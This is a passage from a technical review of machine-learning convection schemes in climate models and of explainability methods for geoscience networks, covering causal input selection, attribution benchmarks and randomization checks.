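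In Kuang's matrices, the heating of a layer depends mainly on the air below it, because storms grow upward. In the network's matrix, every layer depends strongly on the humidity near 200 millibars, about 12 km up. An extra gram of water per kilogram of air at that height dries all the lower layers by more than 10 grams per kilogram per day. The units exaggerate the size of this effect, since air that cold can hold only about 0.1 grams of vapor per kilogram, but the influence still runs in the wrong direction, from upper air to lower air.

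The humidity at that height is mostly a result of convection. Storms carry water up, and in the training data it lasted only about three hours there, so the upper humidity closely tracked the storms below. A toy model shows why using it as a predictor is dangerous. Let $q$ be the extra humidity near the top of the storms and $P$ the strength of convection:

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = aP - \frac{q}{\tau}, \qquad \tau = 3 \text{ hours}$$

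Storm systems change slowly compared with $\tau$, so $q$ stays close to $a\tau P$. A network can therefore fit the training data almost perfectly with $P = q/(a\tau)$. Putting this formula into the simulation in place of real convection gives

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = a\,\frac{q}{a\tau} - \frac{q}{\tau} = 0$$

A stray patch of moisture that should disappear within hours now persists indefinitely. If the network also overestimates convection by 10%, the patch grows by a factor of $e$ every 30 hours, or about 120-fold in six days. In the full simulation, Brenowitz and Bretherton describe the feedback loop as involving the wind. More moisture aloft makes the network predict more rain and heating, the heated air rises faster, and the rising air carries up more moisture.

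Human experts have made a similar mistake. Some older convection formulas computed rainfall from the inflow of moist air, although critics argued that rainfall drives the inflow. Those formulas also produced storms the size of a grid cell.

### What removing the inputs showed

Brenowitz and Bretherton then trained a network without humidity above the level of about 450 millibars or temperature above about 225 millibars. A coarse model using this network ran for up to 100 days without crashing. The network's responses to the remaining inputs were about ten times smaller and mostly closer to Kuang's. Over ten days, the model's errors in temperature and humidity were about half those without any parameterization of small-scale processes.

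This experiment is much stronger evidence than the gradient map alone, although the researchers changed two things at once. Besides removing certain heights, they set the network's predicted heating and moistening there to zero, before a separate correction for average errors. The simulation was also inaccurate despite being stable, as the main tropical circulation soon fell to half its proper strength and the tropics later had 40% too little net rainfall.

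Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Stabilizing Machine-Learning Parametrizations of Convection*, asked whether the response matrix could predict a crash before anyone ran the coupled simulation. They combined it with simplified equations for gravity waves, in which buoyancy pulls displaced air back toward its original height. If $v$ lists the humidity, temperature and vertical wind at every height, a wave with wavenumber $k$ obeys

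$$\frac{dv}{dt} = T_k v$$

where the matrix $T_k$ contains both the network's responses and the wave physics. Each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $T_k$ describes one kind of wave. Its real part is the growth rate, and $-\mathrm{Im}(\lambda)/k$ is the speed. Growing waves that traveled faster than about 5 m/s went with crashes, while growing waves that stayed in place did not.

The team then set parts of the response matrix to zero, to see which upper-air inputs were responsible.

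| Upper-air inputs kept | Speed of fastest growing wave | Coupled simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Humidity and temperature | 50 m/s | Crashed |
| Humidity only | 50 m/s | Not tested |
| Temperature only | 100 m/s | Not tested |
| Neither | 1 m/s | Stable |

Removing only upper humidity, which had stood out in the first analysis, doubled the speed of the fastest-growing wave. The gradient map had led the researchers to the right part of the atmosphere but had not shown them what to remove. However, a network retrained without upper humidity might have behaved better than one whose response to it was set to zero. A network trained on both inputs may use one to offset the other, as with suppressor variables, so deleting one can leave the other unbalanced.

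Brenowitz and colleagues also studied networks trained on a superparameterized model, a climate model with a small storm simulation inside each grid cell. One of these networks crashed every simulation within 15 days. It still crashed after about three days when the researchers removed the top half of its humidity and temperature inputs. It ran longer when they averaged its predictions over 128 randomly perturbed copies of each input, but only when the perturbations reached about 20%. They suspect that this network simply fitted its training data imperfectly. Crashes therefore do not always come from the same non-causal correlation.

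Gradients at single points were misleading for another network from the superparameterized model. They implied growing waves that travel faster than 300 m/s, which is physically absurd, yet the network had already run successfully for several simulated years. The gradients were noisy, and averaging them over slightly perturbed inputs left only a few slowly growing waves.

A model can also learn a wrong dependence without making the simulation crash. A random forest predicts by averaging examples from its training data, so it cannot produce heating outside the range of those examples, and it tends to stay stable when coupled to a climate model. That stability does not show that the forest responds correctly to changes in its inputs. *Using machine learning to parameterize moist convection* (2018) reports that the linear response of one such forest resembled that of cloud-resolving simulations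 in some respects.

### Selecting inputs by causal discovery

Brenowitz and Bretherton called their fix crude and wanted an automatic way to find the true causal relationships. Iglesias-Suarez, Gentine and colleagues (2023) tried an automatic method in *Causally-informed Deep Learning to Improve Climate Models and Projections*, using data from a superparameterized model. They trained 65 networks, one for each output, and used a causal discovery algorithm to choose each network's inputs from 94 candidates.

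The algorithm drops an input if it no longer correlates with the output when the strongest other inputs are held fixed. Suppose lower humidity $L$ drives convection $P$, with $P = L + e$, where $e$ is the part of $P$ that can't be predicted from $L$. If upper humidity $U$ also follows $L$, with its own independent noise $n$, then $U = L + n$. $U$ and $P$ are correlated, but once $L$ is known, $U$ gives no further information about $P$, so the algorithm drops $U$.

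Now suppose that convection itself carries the moisture up, so that $U = P + n$. If the variance of $e$ is 0.25 and that of $n$ is 0.05, the correlation between $U$ and $P$ with $L$ held fixed is

$$\frac{0.25}{\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.30}} \approx 0.91$$

The algorithm would keep $U$, even though $U$ is an effect of convection. Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues could largely avoid this problem because their model computes the inputs before it runs the storm simulation in each time step, so an input cannot be caused by the output it predicts. The three-hourly data in the earlier study made that order unclear, so the same algorithm might well have kept the input that made those simulations crash.

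Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues ran the algorithm separately for each of 8,192 columns of air and kept the inputs it selected often enough. They kept about half of the 94 inputs for a typical output. The causal interpretation assumes that the data include every common cause of the inputs and outputs, but ozone and condensed water were missing from the inputs.

On held-out data, the networks with selected inputs were about as accurate as otherwise identical networks with all 94 inputs. But in year-long coupled simulations, the networks with selected inputs produced a single tropical rain belt, as in the original model, while those with all 94 produced two rain belts, too little rain and a tropical atmosphere that was too cold. SHAP scores for the full set linked heating near the surface to temperatures throughout the atmosphere, with no clear pattern.

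These scattered links may not have caused the second rain belt. An earlier network that other researchers trained on the same data with all the inputs reproduced the original climate very well, so a good simulation did not require causal selection. Networks whose inputs passed a single selection threshold for all outputs had errors similar to those of networks with all the inputs. Causal selection was also not sufficient for a good simulation. Several stricter thresholds made the simulation unstable, as did smaller networks with the best selection, whereas the larger networks with all 94 inputs ran stably.

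Chance in training could explain part of the difference. *Crowdsourcing the Frontier* (2025) used coupled simulations to test designs from a public competition, and most ran stably at low resolution. In one configuration, however, a design crashed during the fourth simulated year with one set of random starting weights. Comparing a single set of causal networks with a single non-causal set cannot separate the effect of the inputs from this kind of chance variation.

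The main reason to prefer causes to correlations is that causal relationships should still hold when conditions change. Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues tested this with an ocean 4°C warmer. The networks with causally selected inputs did poorly, and not substantially better than the networks without causal selection. A network can have the right inputs and still misrepresent how convection responds to temperatures and humidities outside its training data.

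Kühbacher, Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Physically Consistent Deep Learning For Climate Model Parameterizations*, proposed training a network with a penalty on the absolute size of its first-layer weights, then removing inputs whose weights stay small and continuing to train with the rest. On held-out data, this method was nearly as accurate as causal discovery and used about a third of the computation. The SHAP maps no longer showed links from the stratosphere to the lower atmosphere.

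The penalty favors inputs that help prediction, whether or not they are causes. If two inputs are interchangeable, it can keep either one. The clean maps are weak evidence that the method found the physical drivers, because a network cannot depend on an input it does not receive. The researchers also chose the strength of the penalty partly by how physically consistent the selected inputs were.

The two studies interpret tests in warmer climates differently. Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues found it reassuring that the selected inputs hardly changed, because the laws of physics stay the same. Kühbacher and colleagues saw a shift in the selected inputs at around 100 millibars as strong evidence for their method, because storms reach higher in a warmer climate. Each argument is reasonable by itself, but if both stability and change can count as confirmation, researchers need to say beforehand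 which inputs should shift and how far.

Kühbacher and colleagues tested their method only on held-out data, not in a coupled simulation. They also report that non-causal correlations were not closely related to instability in the earlier causal study. More recent work has achieved stability in other ways. In *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) ran a decade-long climate simulation with a learned scheme for cloud droplets and ice. They attribute its stability to physical constraints and repeated testing in the coupled model, and confirm that good results on held-out data are not enough to ensure stability. The scheme has not yet reduced the model's average errors.

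Researchers have also applied causal methods to emulators, which are fast statistical substitutes for a whole climate model. *Causal Climate Emulation with Bayesian Filtering* (2025) describes an emulator that learns a causal structure and produces stable long-term projections. *Learning Hierarchical Causal Representations of the Effects of Forcings on Temperature* (2026) warns that flexible emulators may overfit correlations specific to the emission scenarios used in training.

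### Faulty strategies in satellite images

A network that interprets satellite images has no feedback loop to make its errors grow, so researchers have to look for faults deliberately. Mitchell, Ver Hoef and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning*, give an example from ordinary photography. Lapuschkin and colleagues used relevance propagation to examine a network that recognized horses, and found a fault before the network failed in use. In some pictures the network relied on the horse, but in others it relied on a source tag that happened to appear on many horse photos, or on poles in the background.

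Hilburn, Ebert-Uphoff and Miller later applied the same approach to GREMLIN, a convolutional network that estimates radar reflectivity (the strength of the echo from rain and hail) from satellite images. According to Mitchell and colleagues, Hilburn's team identified four main strategies behind the network's high estimates. All four appeared meaningful, so GREMLIN is not a documented case of reliance on a spurious correlation.

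That result doesn't rule out a rare fault. Each relevance map describes one image, and a person has to interpret it. If a network used a faulty strategy on 1% of images, a researcher who examined 50 randomly chosen maps would have a $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%, chance of missing it.

Mitchell and colleagues instead built a model whose complete strategy people can inspect. Its task was to find overshooting tops, the bumps that form where a strong updraft pushes through the flat top of a thunderstorm. They are often a sign of severe weather. The model is an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate scores:

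$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

The model has only three inputs for each location: brightness, cloud-top temperature, and the texture of cold clouds. Researchers can plot each curve $f_i$ and edit it without retraining the model.

The brightness curve had an unexpected spike, which gave some dark areas a positive score. The researchers first thought the model had learned to recognize the shadows of overshooting tops. When they looked at where these brightness values occurred, they found small low clouds and other dark surfaces, never the tops of thunderstorms, so they flattened the spike. The model did use shadows, but through the curves that combine brightness with texture or temperature. Although the model was fully transparent, the researchers had to check the images to discover that their plausible first explanation was wrong.

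The spike also may not be a fault, because the model adds its scores, and a positive score for brightness may only offset a negative score for temperature. After editing, the model found 14% of the labeled convection instead of 7%, and the share of its detections that matched a label fell from 52% to 49%. These figures don't establish whether the spike was a fault, because the researchers had also increased the weight on texture. The labels also came from a radar product that marks convection in general, so even an ideal detector of overshooting tops would miss most of the labeled convection.

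One error remained that no edit could fix. The model also marked the edge of a plume of high cloud next to a real overshooting top, because the texture measure responds to any sharp contrast between bright and dark. Texture is physically relevant, and experts use it too, but this measure does not distinguish plume edges from overshooting tops.

### The ocean south of Africa

In *Forecasting large-scale circulation regimes using deformable convolutional neural networks*, Nielsen, Iosifidis and Karstoft (2022) forecast which of four common winter weather patterns would prevail over the North Atlantic and Europe up to 15 days ahead. An ordinary convolutional layer scans a map with a fixed grid of points. Their network used deformable layers, which also learn where to move those points and so can combine information from places farther apart.

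The researchers trained one version on a reanalysis covering 1836 to 1980 and then on a newer one covering 1981 onward. They trained a second version on only the newer data. For forecasts ten days ahead, the first version was right 42% of the time and the second 32%. A forecast that the current pattern would continue was right 34% of the time.

The Integrated Gradients map for the second version highlighted many regions for a change of pattern in November 2015, including the ocean south of Africa. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledged that this ocean could in theory affect European weather, but they thought it more likely that the network had failed to identify the relevant regions, because its accuracy was low.

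So they treated the region as a mistake because the forecasts were poor. Yet the better network also got this forecast wrong, with a map that they considered mostly sensible. The second version still had some skill. On a measure of how well its probabilities separate the four patterns, where 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.564 at 15 days, slightly above a random forest's 0.559. Its training also gave extra weight to rare patterns, which can reduce plain accuracy.

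Another possible explanation is the way they computed the map. They added random noise to the input many times, computed an attribution each time, and squared the scores before averaging them. Squaring removes the sign, so a region whose score alternates between 1 and −1 gets the same average as a region that always scores 1. Without squaring, its average would be 0. A network trained on too little data may well have erratic gradients, and this method would turn them into bright regions all over the map, even where the network doesn't depend consistently on the weather.

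Nielsen and colleagues also suggest that the second version might be more useful for discovering new teleconnections, because pretraining seems to focus the network on nearby regions. A distant highlighted region could therefore be either a new teleconnection or an error, and the map alone isn't enough to tell which. The researchers did not test whether altering the ocean south of Africa in the input changed the forecasts.

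### Finding a fault and proving it

In the convection case, the coupled simulations crashed before anyone explained the network or treated its strong dependence on upper humidity as a problem. That dependence was probably already present when the earlier single-column tests succeeded, because networks prepared like the single-column version also had it. The explanation was still very useful, since it narrowed about 70 inputs to a few layers and suggested an experiment.

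Leaving out an input can also reveal a fault, without a crash or a heat map. Zhou and Zhang's ENSO transformer, for example, made slightly better long-range forecasts without eastern Pacific winds. This kind of test depends less on what an expert expects to see, but it only finds correlations that already fail in the test data. A correlation that holds throughout the test period but breaks in a warmer climate would look useful.

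Showing that a network relies on a spurious correlation requires evidence about both the network and the climate. The response matrix and the removal experiment showed that the network depended on upper humidity, and Kuang's perturbed simulations indicated that real convection does not. For the ocean south of Africa, there is no removal experiment or physical simulation.

An implausible link can be causal in the training data. The algorithm of Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues kept some weak links between heating in the upper stratosphere and conditions throughout the atmosphere below. They suggest that these links arise because the simulated atmosphere ends too low to properly represent the exchange between the stratosphere and the air beneath it. If so, the network learned a causal link in the simulated atmosphere that may not exist in the real one.

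## How accurately explanation methods describe a network

To check whether a heat map is faithful, researchers have to know what the network does, which they usually don't. They can get around this by using synthetic data. They write a formula that links the inputs to the target, train a network until it predicts the target almost perfectly, and compare the network's heat maps with the formula.

### A benchmark with a known answer

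Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, designed such a test to resemble a common climate problem, predicting a region's climate from a global map of sea surface temperature. They generated a million random maps with 458 grid points each, using the correlations between places in observed monthly temperatures. Neighboring parts of this artificial ocean therefore tend to warm and cool together. The target is a sum of separate functions, one for each grid point:

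$$F(X) = C_1(X_1) + C_2(X_2) + \dots + C_{458}(X_{458}), \qquad C_i(0) = 0$$

Each function has six straight segments with random slopes, so warming and cooling can have effects of different sizes, as El Niño and La Niña do. Because the points do not interact, the correct contribution of point $i$, relative to an average ocean, is exactly $C_i(x_i)$.

Mamalakis and colleagues trained a fully connected network, in which each neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer, on 900,000 of the maps. The network explained just over 99% of the variance in the other 100,000, while a linear regression explained 65%. The researchers then correlated each method's heat maps with the true contributions. The average correlation was about 0.8 for input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, the z-rule of relevance propagation (the first rule described earlier, without the stabilizing $\epsilon$)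 and occlusion, which sets one grid point to zero and records how much the prediction changes. It was almost zero for plain gradients and for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input.

The gradients measure sensitivity, while the benchmark evaluates contributions, so the low score does not mean that the gradients described the network badly. A point's contribution can change sign between warm and cold months while its gradient stays the same.

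The α1β0 rule passes relevance back only through positive contributions, so it can show the wrong direction for an input's effect. In one example, the Atlantic lowered the target, but the rule's map showed the whole ocean raising it. Every score takes the sign of the prediction because the rule multiplies the prediction by shares that are never negative. Suppose an input adds 1 to the prediction through one neuron and subtracts 3 through another. Its total effect is −2, but the rule counts the first contribution and ignores the second.

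### Signs, zeros and convolutional networks

In a follow-up study, Mamalakis and colleagues tested explanation methods on convolutional networks, which climate scientists often use for maps. They generated 500,000 images of 65 by 65 pixels containing circular and square frames, and trained a network to decide which kind of frame covered more area. The network was right more than 99% of the time. When it answers "squares", each pixel of a square should count for the answer and each pixel of a circle equally against it. The table gives each method's approximate correlation with that pattern in example images.

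| Method | Correlation with correct map | Separates positive from negative | Can give a zero input a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation, composite rule | 0.8–0.9 | Yes | No |
| Composite rule with a flat first layer | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5–0.6 | Yes | Yes, with a nonzero baseline |
| Deep SHAP | 0.5–0.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Input times gradient, or z-rule | 0.5–0.6 | Yes | No |
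| PatternAttribution | 0.4 | No | Yes |
| α1β0 rule | 0.1–0.2 | No | No |

Deep SHAP is a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, and PatternAttribution is designed to separate the useful signal in an input from distracting variation. The composite rule uses the z-rule in the fully connected layers and α1β0 in the convolutional layers. This combination keeps the signs of the relevance values and avoids much of the noise found in the gradients of deep networks. The flat variant also spreads relevance evenly over the inputs of the first layer, which makes the map coarser.

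To test the last column, the researchers subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network's first layer to compensate, so that every prediction stayed the same. Converting temperatures from kelvins to degrees Celsius is a similar change. The pixels inside the frames, previously 1, were now 0. Input times gradient always scores such pixels zero, however the network uses them, and so do most of the relevance propagation rules. The composite rule, the best method on the original images, now left the frames blank except for their edges.

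The composite rule's lead also depends on the definition of the correct map. That definition gives every pixel in a frame the same weight, which assumes that the network counts pixels, but a network could estimate a frame's area from its edges or corners. A faithful map would then highlight those edges or corners and lose points, while a method that spreads its scores smoothly over each frame would gain them. The researchers did not test which strategy their network used.

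They then explained a network that counts atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of moist air) in simulated weather maps, where there is no correct explanation to compare against. This network was almost twice as deep and was right 62% of the time. The explanation maps from gradients, Integrated Gradients and the z-rule were too noisy to interpret, while those from the composite rule and Deep SHAP highlighted the winds around the rivers. The researchers concluded that the network had used those winds. That is plausible, but the noisy maps might also be accurate if the network's output responds erratically to small changes in its input.

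### One prediction, four baselines

An attribution can also look wrong because the reader expects it to explain something else. In their study of baselines, Mamalakis and colleagues used 80 simulations of the climate from 1850 to 2100. They trained a small network to take one simulation's temperature map for a year and estimate the global temperature averaged over all 80. Averaging removes most of the random variability, so the network has to detect the warming that the simulations share. For one simulation's map of 2022, the network predicted 15.4°C, and the researchers explained this prediction relative to four baselines.

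| Baseline | Prediction for the baseline | Difference to explain | Main regions highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C everywhere | about 0°C | +15.4°C | Most of the globe between 55°S and 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

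A linear model with two inputs and invented numbers shows why the Himalayas matter in the second row but not in the first. The model adds 0.5 times the temperature of the tropics to 0.4 times the temperature of the Himalayas. In this example, the tropics warmed from 26.5°C in the 19th century to 27°C in 2022, and the Himalayas warmed from −3.5°C to −1°C.

With a baseline of 0°C, the tropics score $0.5 \times 27 = 13.5$ and the Himalayas $0.4 \times (-1) = -0.4$, which explains why the planet is not frozen. To explain why it is warmer than it was in the 19th century, the baseline has to be the temperatures of that time. The tropics then score $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ and the Himalayas $0.4 \times 2.5 = 1$. Someone studying climate change with the 0°C baseline would overlook the Himalayas' larger contribution to the warming.

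With the 2025 baseline, the maps gave almost no score to the eastern tropical Pacific, even though ENSO made that region differ strongly between the two years. The researchers inferred that the network had learned to ignore ENSO, as it should.

With the same baseline, Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP gave almost identical maps. Comparing one method's map for the 0°C baseline with the other's map for the 1850–1880 baseline would have shown a large disagreement caused by the baselines rather than the methods. The researchers note that geoscience papers typically do not discuss the baseline.

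### Scoring explanations without a known answer

Real climate data come without a formula, so Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, scored explanations on properties that a good explanation should have. They returned to the task of Labe and Barnes, estimating when a temperature map dates from. A fully connected and a convolutional network learned to assign simulated maps for 1920 to 2080 to the right decade, and were right 67% and 71% of the time. For a map of 2068, Deep SHAP and the z-rule gave opposite signs to parts of the North Atlantic, one of the regions that Labe and Barnes had emphasized. The team scored five properties:

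- **Robustness:** the heat map changes little when the input changes slightly.
- **Faithfulness:** altering the highest-scoring grid points changes the prediction.
- **Randomization:** the heat map changes when the researchers randomize the network's weights, or ask about a different decade.
- **Complexity:** the map concentrates its scores in a few places.
- **Localization:** the highest scores fall in a region chosen in advance, here the North Atlantic.

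They rescaled each result so that 0 means no better than a random map and 1 means perfect.

| Property | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | All methods similar, 0.85–0.93 | Wide differences, composite rule best |
| Faithfulness | Input times gradient, Integrated Gradients and z-rule best | Same three best; composite rule, α1β0 and Deep SHAP weaker |
| Randomization | Gradient-based sensitivity methods best, α1β0 worst | Gradient-based sensitivity methods best |
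| Complexity | Attribution methods somewhat better | Attribution methods slightly better, except α1β0 |
| Localization | All low, α1β0 best | All low, FusionGrad best, composite rule worst |

FusionGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of both the input and the network. For the fully connected network, Bommer and colleagues would choose the z-rule, and they suggest adding a sensitivity method because sensitivity methods respond better to changes in the weights.

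Only faithfulness and randomization directly test whether a map describes the network. A method that drew the same map for every input, for example, would be perfectly robust. A low localization score may only mean that the network does not rely on the North Atlantic, as the team acknowledges. Higgs and colleagues also object to robustness, arguing that a small change in the climate near a tipping point can have a large effect, so a good explanation should change too.

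The faithfulness test also favors attributions over gradients, because it replaces up to half of the map and a gradient only describes small changes. The composite rule performed best in the benchmark of circles and squares but was less faithful in this test. The two teams used somewhat different versions of the rule, but the conflict is another reason to doubt that smooth maps are more accurate.

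Developers already use deletion tests to choose an explanation method. *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model* (2025) describes a system that explains rain forecasts made from radar images. Its designers removed inputs in the order of importance given by each method and chose Integrated Gradients because its order made the forecasts deteriorate fastest. Mamalakis and colleagues point out that a deletion test can only rank the methods being compared, and even the best of them may have missed the most important inputs.

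Removing grid points one at a time can create unrealistic combinations of inputs, as SHAP does, so Higgs and colleagues suggest altering physically connected inputs together. Hui and colleagues proposed four scores of their own for the El Niño maps.

### Randomizing the network

A heat map cannot explain what a network has learned if it stays the same after that learning is destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in two ways. First, they replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from last to first, and compared the maps before and after. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorized the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

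Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced almost the same map even when every weight was random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects and requires no training.

Integrated Gradients and input times gradient had mixed results. When the researchers randomized the network's layers, the rank correlation between the original and new maps fell to zero almost at once if the maps kept the signs of their values. Without the signs, the correlation stayed high, and a bird in one picture was still recognizable after they had randomized many layers.

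The reason is that both methods multiply by the input, which does not change. Suppose an El Niño map has anomalies of 3 in the tropical Pacific and 0.3 elsewhere. An untrained network has gradients of roughly equal size everywhere, so input times gradient gives the tropical Pacific scores about ten times larger than the rest of the ocean. A bright tropical Pacific on the explanation map is therefore no evidence that the network has learned anything about ENSO. *Feature salience* (2026), a benchmark with images, compared five attribution methods with baselines that ignore the model, including the raw image itself. It similarly found that explanations follow visually prominent features rather than informative ones.

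Lagerquist, McGovern and Gagne (2020), in *Using Machine Learning and Model Interpretation and Visualization Techniques*, applied these checks to a network that predicts tornadoes an hour ahead from three-dimensional radar images. They averaged the gradient maps for the 100 tornadic storms to which the network gave the highest probabilities. The averaged map highlighted the right rear of the storm, where meteorologists expect a tornado. After the researchers randomized one convolutional layer, 23% of the map's values differed significantly from the original. When they replaced the network with an untrained edge detector, 20% did.

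Lagerquist and colleagues concluded that the maps reflected physical relationships because they could not be trivially reproduced. The percentages support a weaker conclusion, that part of the map depended on the learned weights. For more than three-quarters of the map, the test found no significant difference, though it may have missed some real differences because it compared only the ranks of the values and corrected for the large number of comparisons. The researchers also report that an untrained filter could reproduce most of the map's shape above a height of 2 km.

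A later talk, *Significance-tested and physically constrained interpretation of a deep-learning model for tornadoes* (Lagerquist, 2020), added the test with shuffled labels, in which only 16% of the values differed. Class-activation maps, which use the last convolutional layer to show how strongly each area supports a prediction, did much better, with 66% to 81% of values differing across the three checks. They are coarser because they give each location a single score instead of one for each radar variable.

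Passing a randomization check is a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on every weight in the network and still describe it wrongly. Failing the check does not always show that a method is inaccurate. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), a study of explanations for time series, cites work by Yona and Greenfeld showing that the check's results depend on the data. For example, if every image contains one bright object on an empty background, the maps of very different networks may all highlight that object.

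### When methods disagree

Researchers outside climate science have measured how often explanation methods disagree. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Krishna and colleagues in which LIME, SHAP and gradient methods gave substantially different explanations of the same model, and practitioners could not reliably resolve the differences. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods widely treated as interchangeable.

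Much of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods compute different quantities. Higgs and colleagues showed this in 2026 with their network for the Lorenz-63 system. They calculated gradients, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients using derivatives from the Lorenz equations instead of the network's, which gave each family of methods its own reference. The sizes of the attribution scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference for every method except the α1β0 rule. Correlations with the reference for the other kind of attribution were only 0.19 to 0.33.

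*Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore recommends checking that two methods explain the same output, use the same baseline and treat missing inputs the same way, then measuring each method's approximation error. A difference is a substantive disagreement only if it remains after these checks. The opposite signs in the North Atlantic are stronger evidence of such a disagreement than most differences are, because Deep SHAP and the z-rule both used a baseline of zero there. Bommer and colleagues attribute the opposite signs to how each method passes scores back through the network.

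Settings within a single method can matter as much as the choice of method. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) compares different ways of altering the input to networks that detect floods in satellite radar images. It warns that explanations can agree closely and still all be wrong.

That warning applies to the common advice, which Mamalakis and colleagues also give, to use several methods and look for where they agree. In their test with circles and squares, input times gradient and the z-rule gave identical maps because they are the same calculation for this kind of network. Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP gave similar maps. A majority vote would have favored these four methods over the composite rule, which was closer to the correct map. Agreement is better evidence when the methods work differently, such as when a gradient map and an experiment that alters the input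 highlight the same region.

### Near-perfect skill and the right function

The benchmarks with a known answer assume that a network with near-perfect skill has learned the formula used to generate the data. Mamalakis and colleagues state this assumption, and they generated a million maps to make it as likely as possible to hold. But their results suggest that the network learned something noticeably different from the formula.

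The evidence comes from occlusion. If the network had learned the formula exactly, setting point $i$ to zero would change its output by

$$F(x) - F(x \text{ with } x_i = 0) = C_i(x_i) - C_i(0) = C_i(x_i)$$

This is the correct answer, so occlusion would have scored 1 if the network had learned the formula exactly. It scored about 0.8, and because occlusion involves no approximation, the shortfall must come from the network. Input times gradient likewise describes a linear model exactly, but its maps of the linear regression had an average correlation of only 0.55 with the truth, because the regression had not learned the formula.

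In the earlier example with two interchangeable inputs, a network that ignored one of them still explained 99% of the variance. Neighboring points in this artificial ocean are also correlated, so the network can rely on them in the wrong proportions with little loss of skill. A map that described the network accurately would show those wrong proportions, and the benchmark would count them as errors in the map. The scores of about 0.8 therefore probably understate how accurate the best methods are, and they are not precise enough to show which of those methods is most accurate. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* likewise finds that models with matching predictions can get different attributions.

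The Lorenz-63 test shows the same gap in a system with interacting variables. The network accounted for 99.99% of the variance, but its explanations matched the equations worst in the stable parts of the system, where its forecasts were best. Small errors hardly grow in those regions, so a network can respond wrongly to its inputs and still forecast well. In the unstable region, the network had to get the direction of fastest error growth right, and its explanations matched the equations better even though its forecasts were worse. Higgs and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether operational weather models have the same gap.

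A benchmark whose target is made of separate contributions also leaves out interactions between inputs, one of the hardest cases. When inputs interact, as moisture and rising air do in producing rain, there is no single correct way to divide their combined effect between them, so the benchmark has no correct answer to compare an explanation with. The networks in these tests are also far smaller than AI weather models, for which software such as *GeoXplain* (2026) already produces attribution maps on demand.

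A perfect score would show only that a method accurately describes networks like the one in the test, not that the network represents the physics correctly. The response matrix of Brenowitz and Bretherton's convection network, for example, accurately described a network that represented some of the physics incorrectly.

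## Experiments on whether networks learn the equations behind their data

A network that predicts almost perfectly has not necessarily learned the formula that produced its training data. Researchers have trained many networks on data from equations they chose, to find out how much equally skilful networks can differ.

### Ten networks for one task

Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, started from the artificial ocean of the earlier benchmark, in which each grid cell makes its own separate contribution to the target. They then made the cells more and more alike. If $\Sigma$ is the table of correlations between all pairs of cells and $J$ is a table of the same size filled with ones, each step computes

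$$\Sigma_{\text{new}} = (1 - w)\,\Sigma_{\text{old}} + w J$$

with $w$ rising from 0.1 to 0.9 over nine steps. The effect is to shrink the local patterns on each map and add a random warming or cooling that is the same everywhere. By this formula, two cells that are uncorrelated in the real ocean have a correlation of 0.1 after the first step, 0.5 after the third and 0.94 after the sixth.

For each of the nine oceans, Krell and colleagues generated training sets of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million maps. They trained ten networks on each set, 360 in all, and the ten differed only in their random starting weights. They then explained the networks' predictions with input times gradient and SHAP, and compared each explanation with the correct contributions and with the explanations of the other networks. (They also tried LIME but dropped it, because its maps had practically no correlation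 with the correct ones.)

With 1,000 training maps, the average match with the correct contributions did not get worse as the cells became more alike. It improved at first, and the researchers suspect this was because smoother maps made the task easier. But the spread around the average grew, especially at the sixth step. A single network trained on such data could produce an explanation close to the truth or a very poor one, depending on its random starting weights. With a million training maps, nearly all the explanations matched the correct contributions, however strong the correlations were.

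Real climate records are at the small end of this range. A monthly record that began in 1850 contains about 2,100 maps, and neighboring months resemble each other. Unlike a real target, the benchmark's also has no unpredictable part, so with enough data even tiny differences between two nearly identical cells reveal what each contributes. However, the spread increased sharply only when every pair of cells on the globe was more strongly correlated than distant parts of the real ocean usually are.

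The spread could have come from the explanation methods, which might be less accurate when inputs are correlated, or from the networks themselves. To separate the two, Krell and colleagues set 50 randomly chosen cells to zero and compared the change in the output with the sum of those cells' scores. They did this 30 times for each map. The agreement hardly depended on the strength of the correlations, so stronger correlations had not made the explanations much less accurate. They concluded that the networks had learned different functions for the same task, as the algebra of interchangeable inputs predicts.

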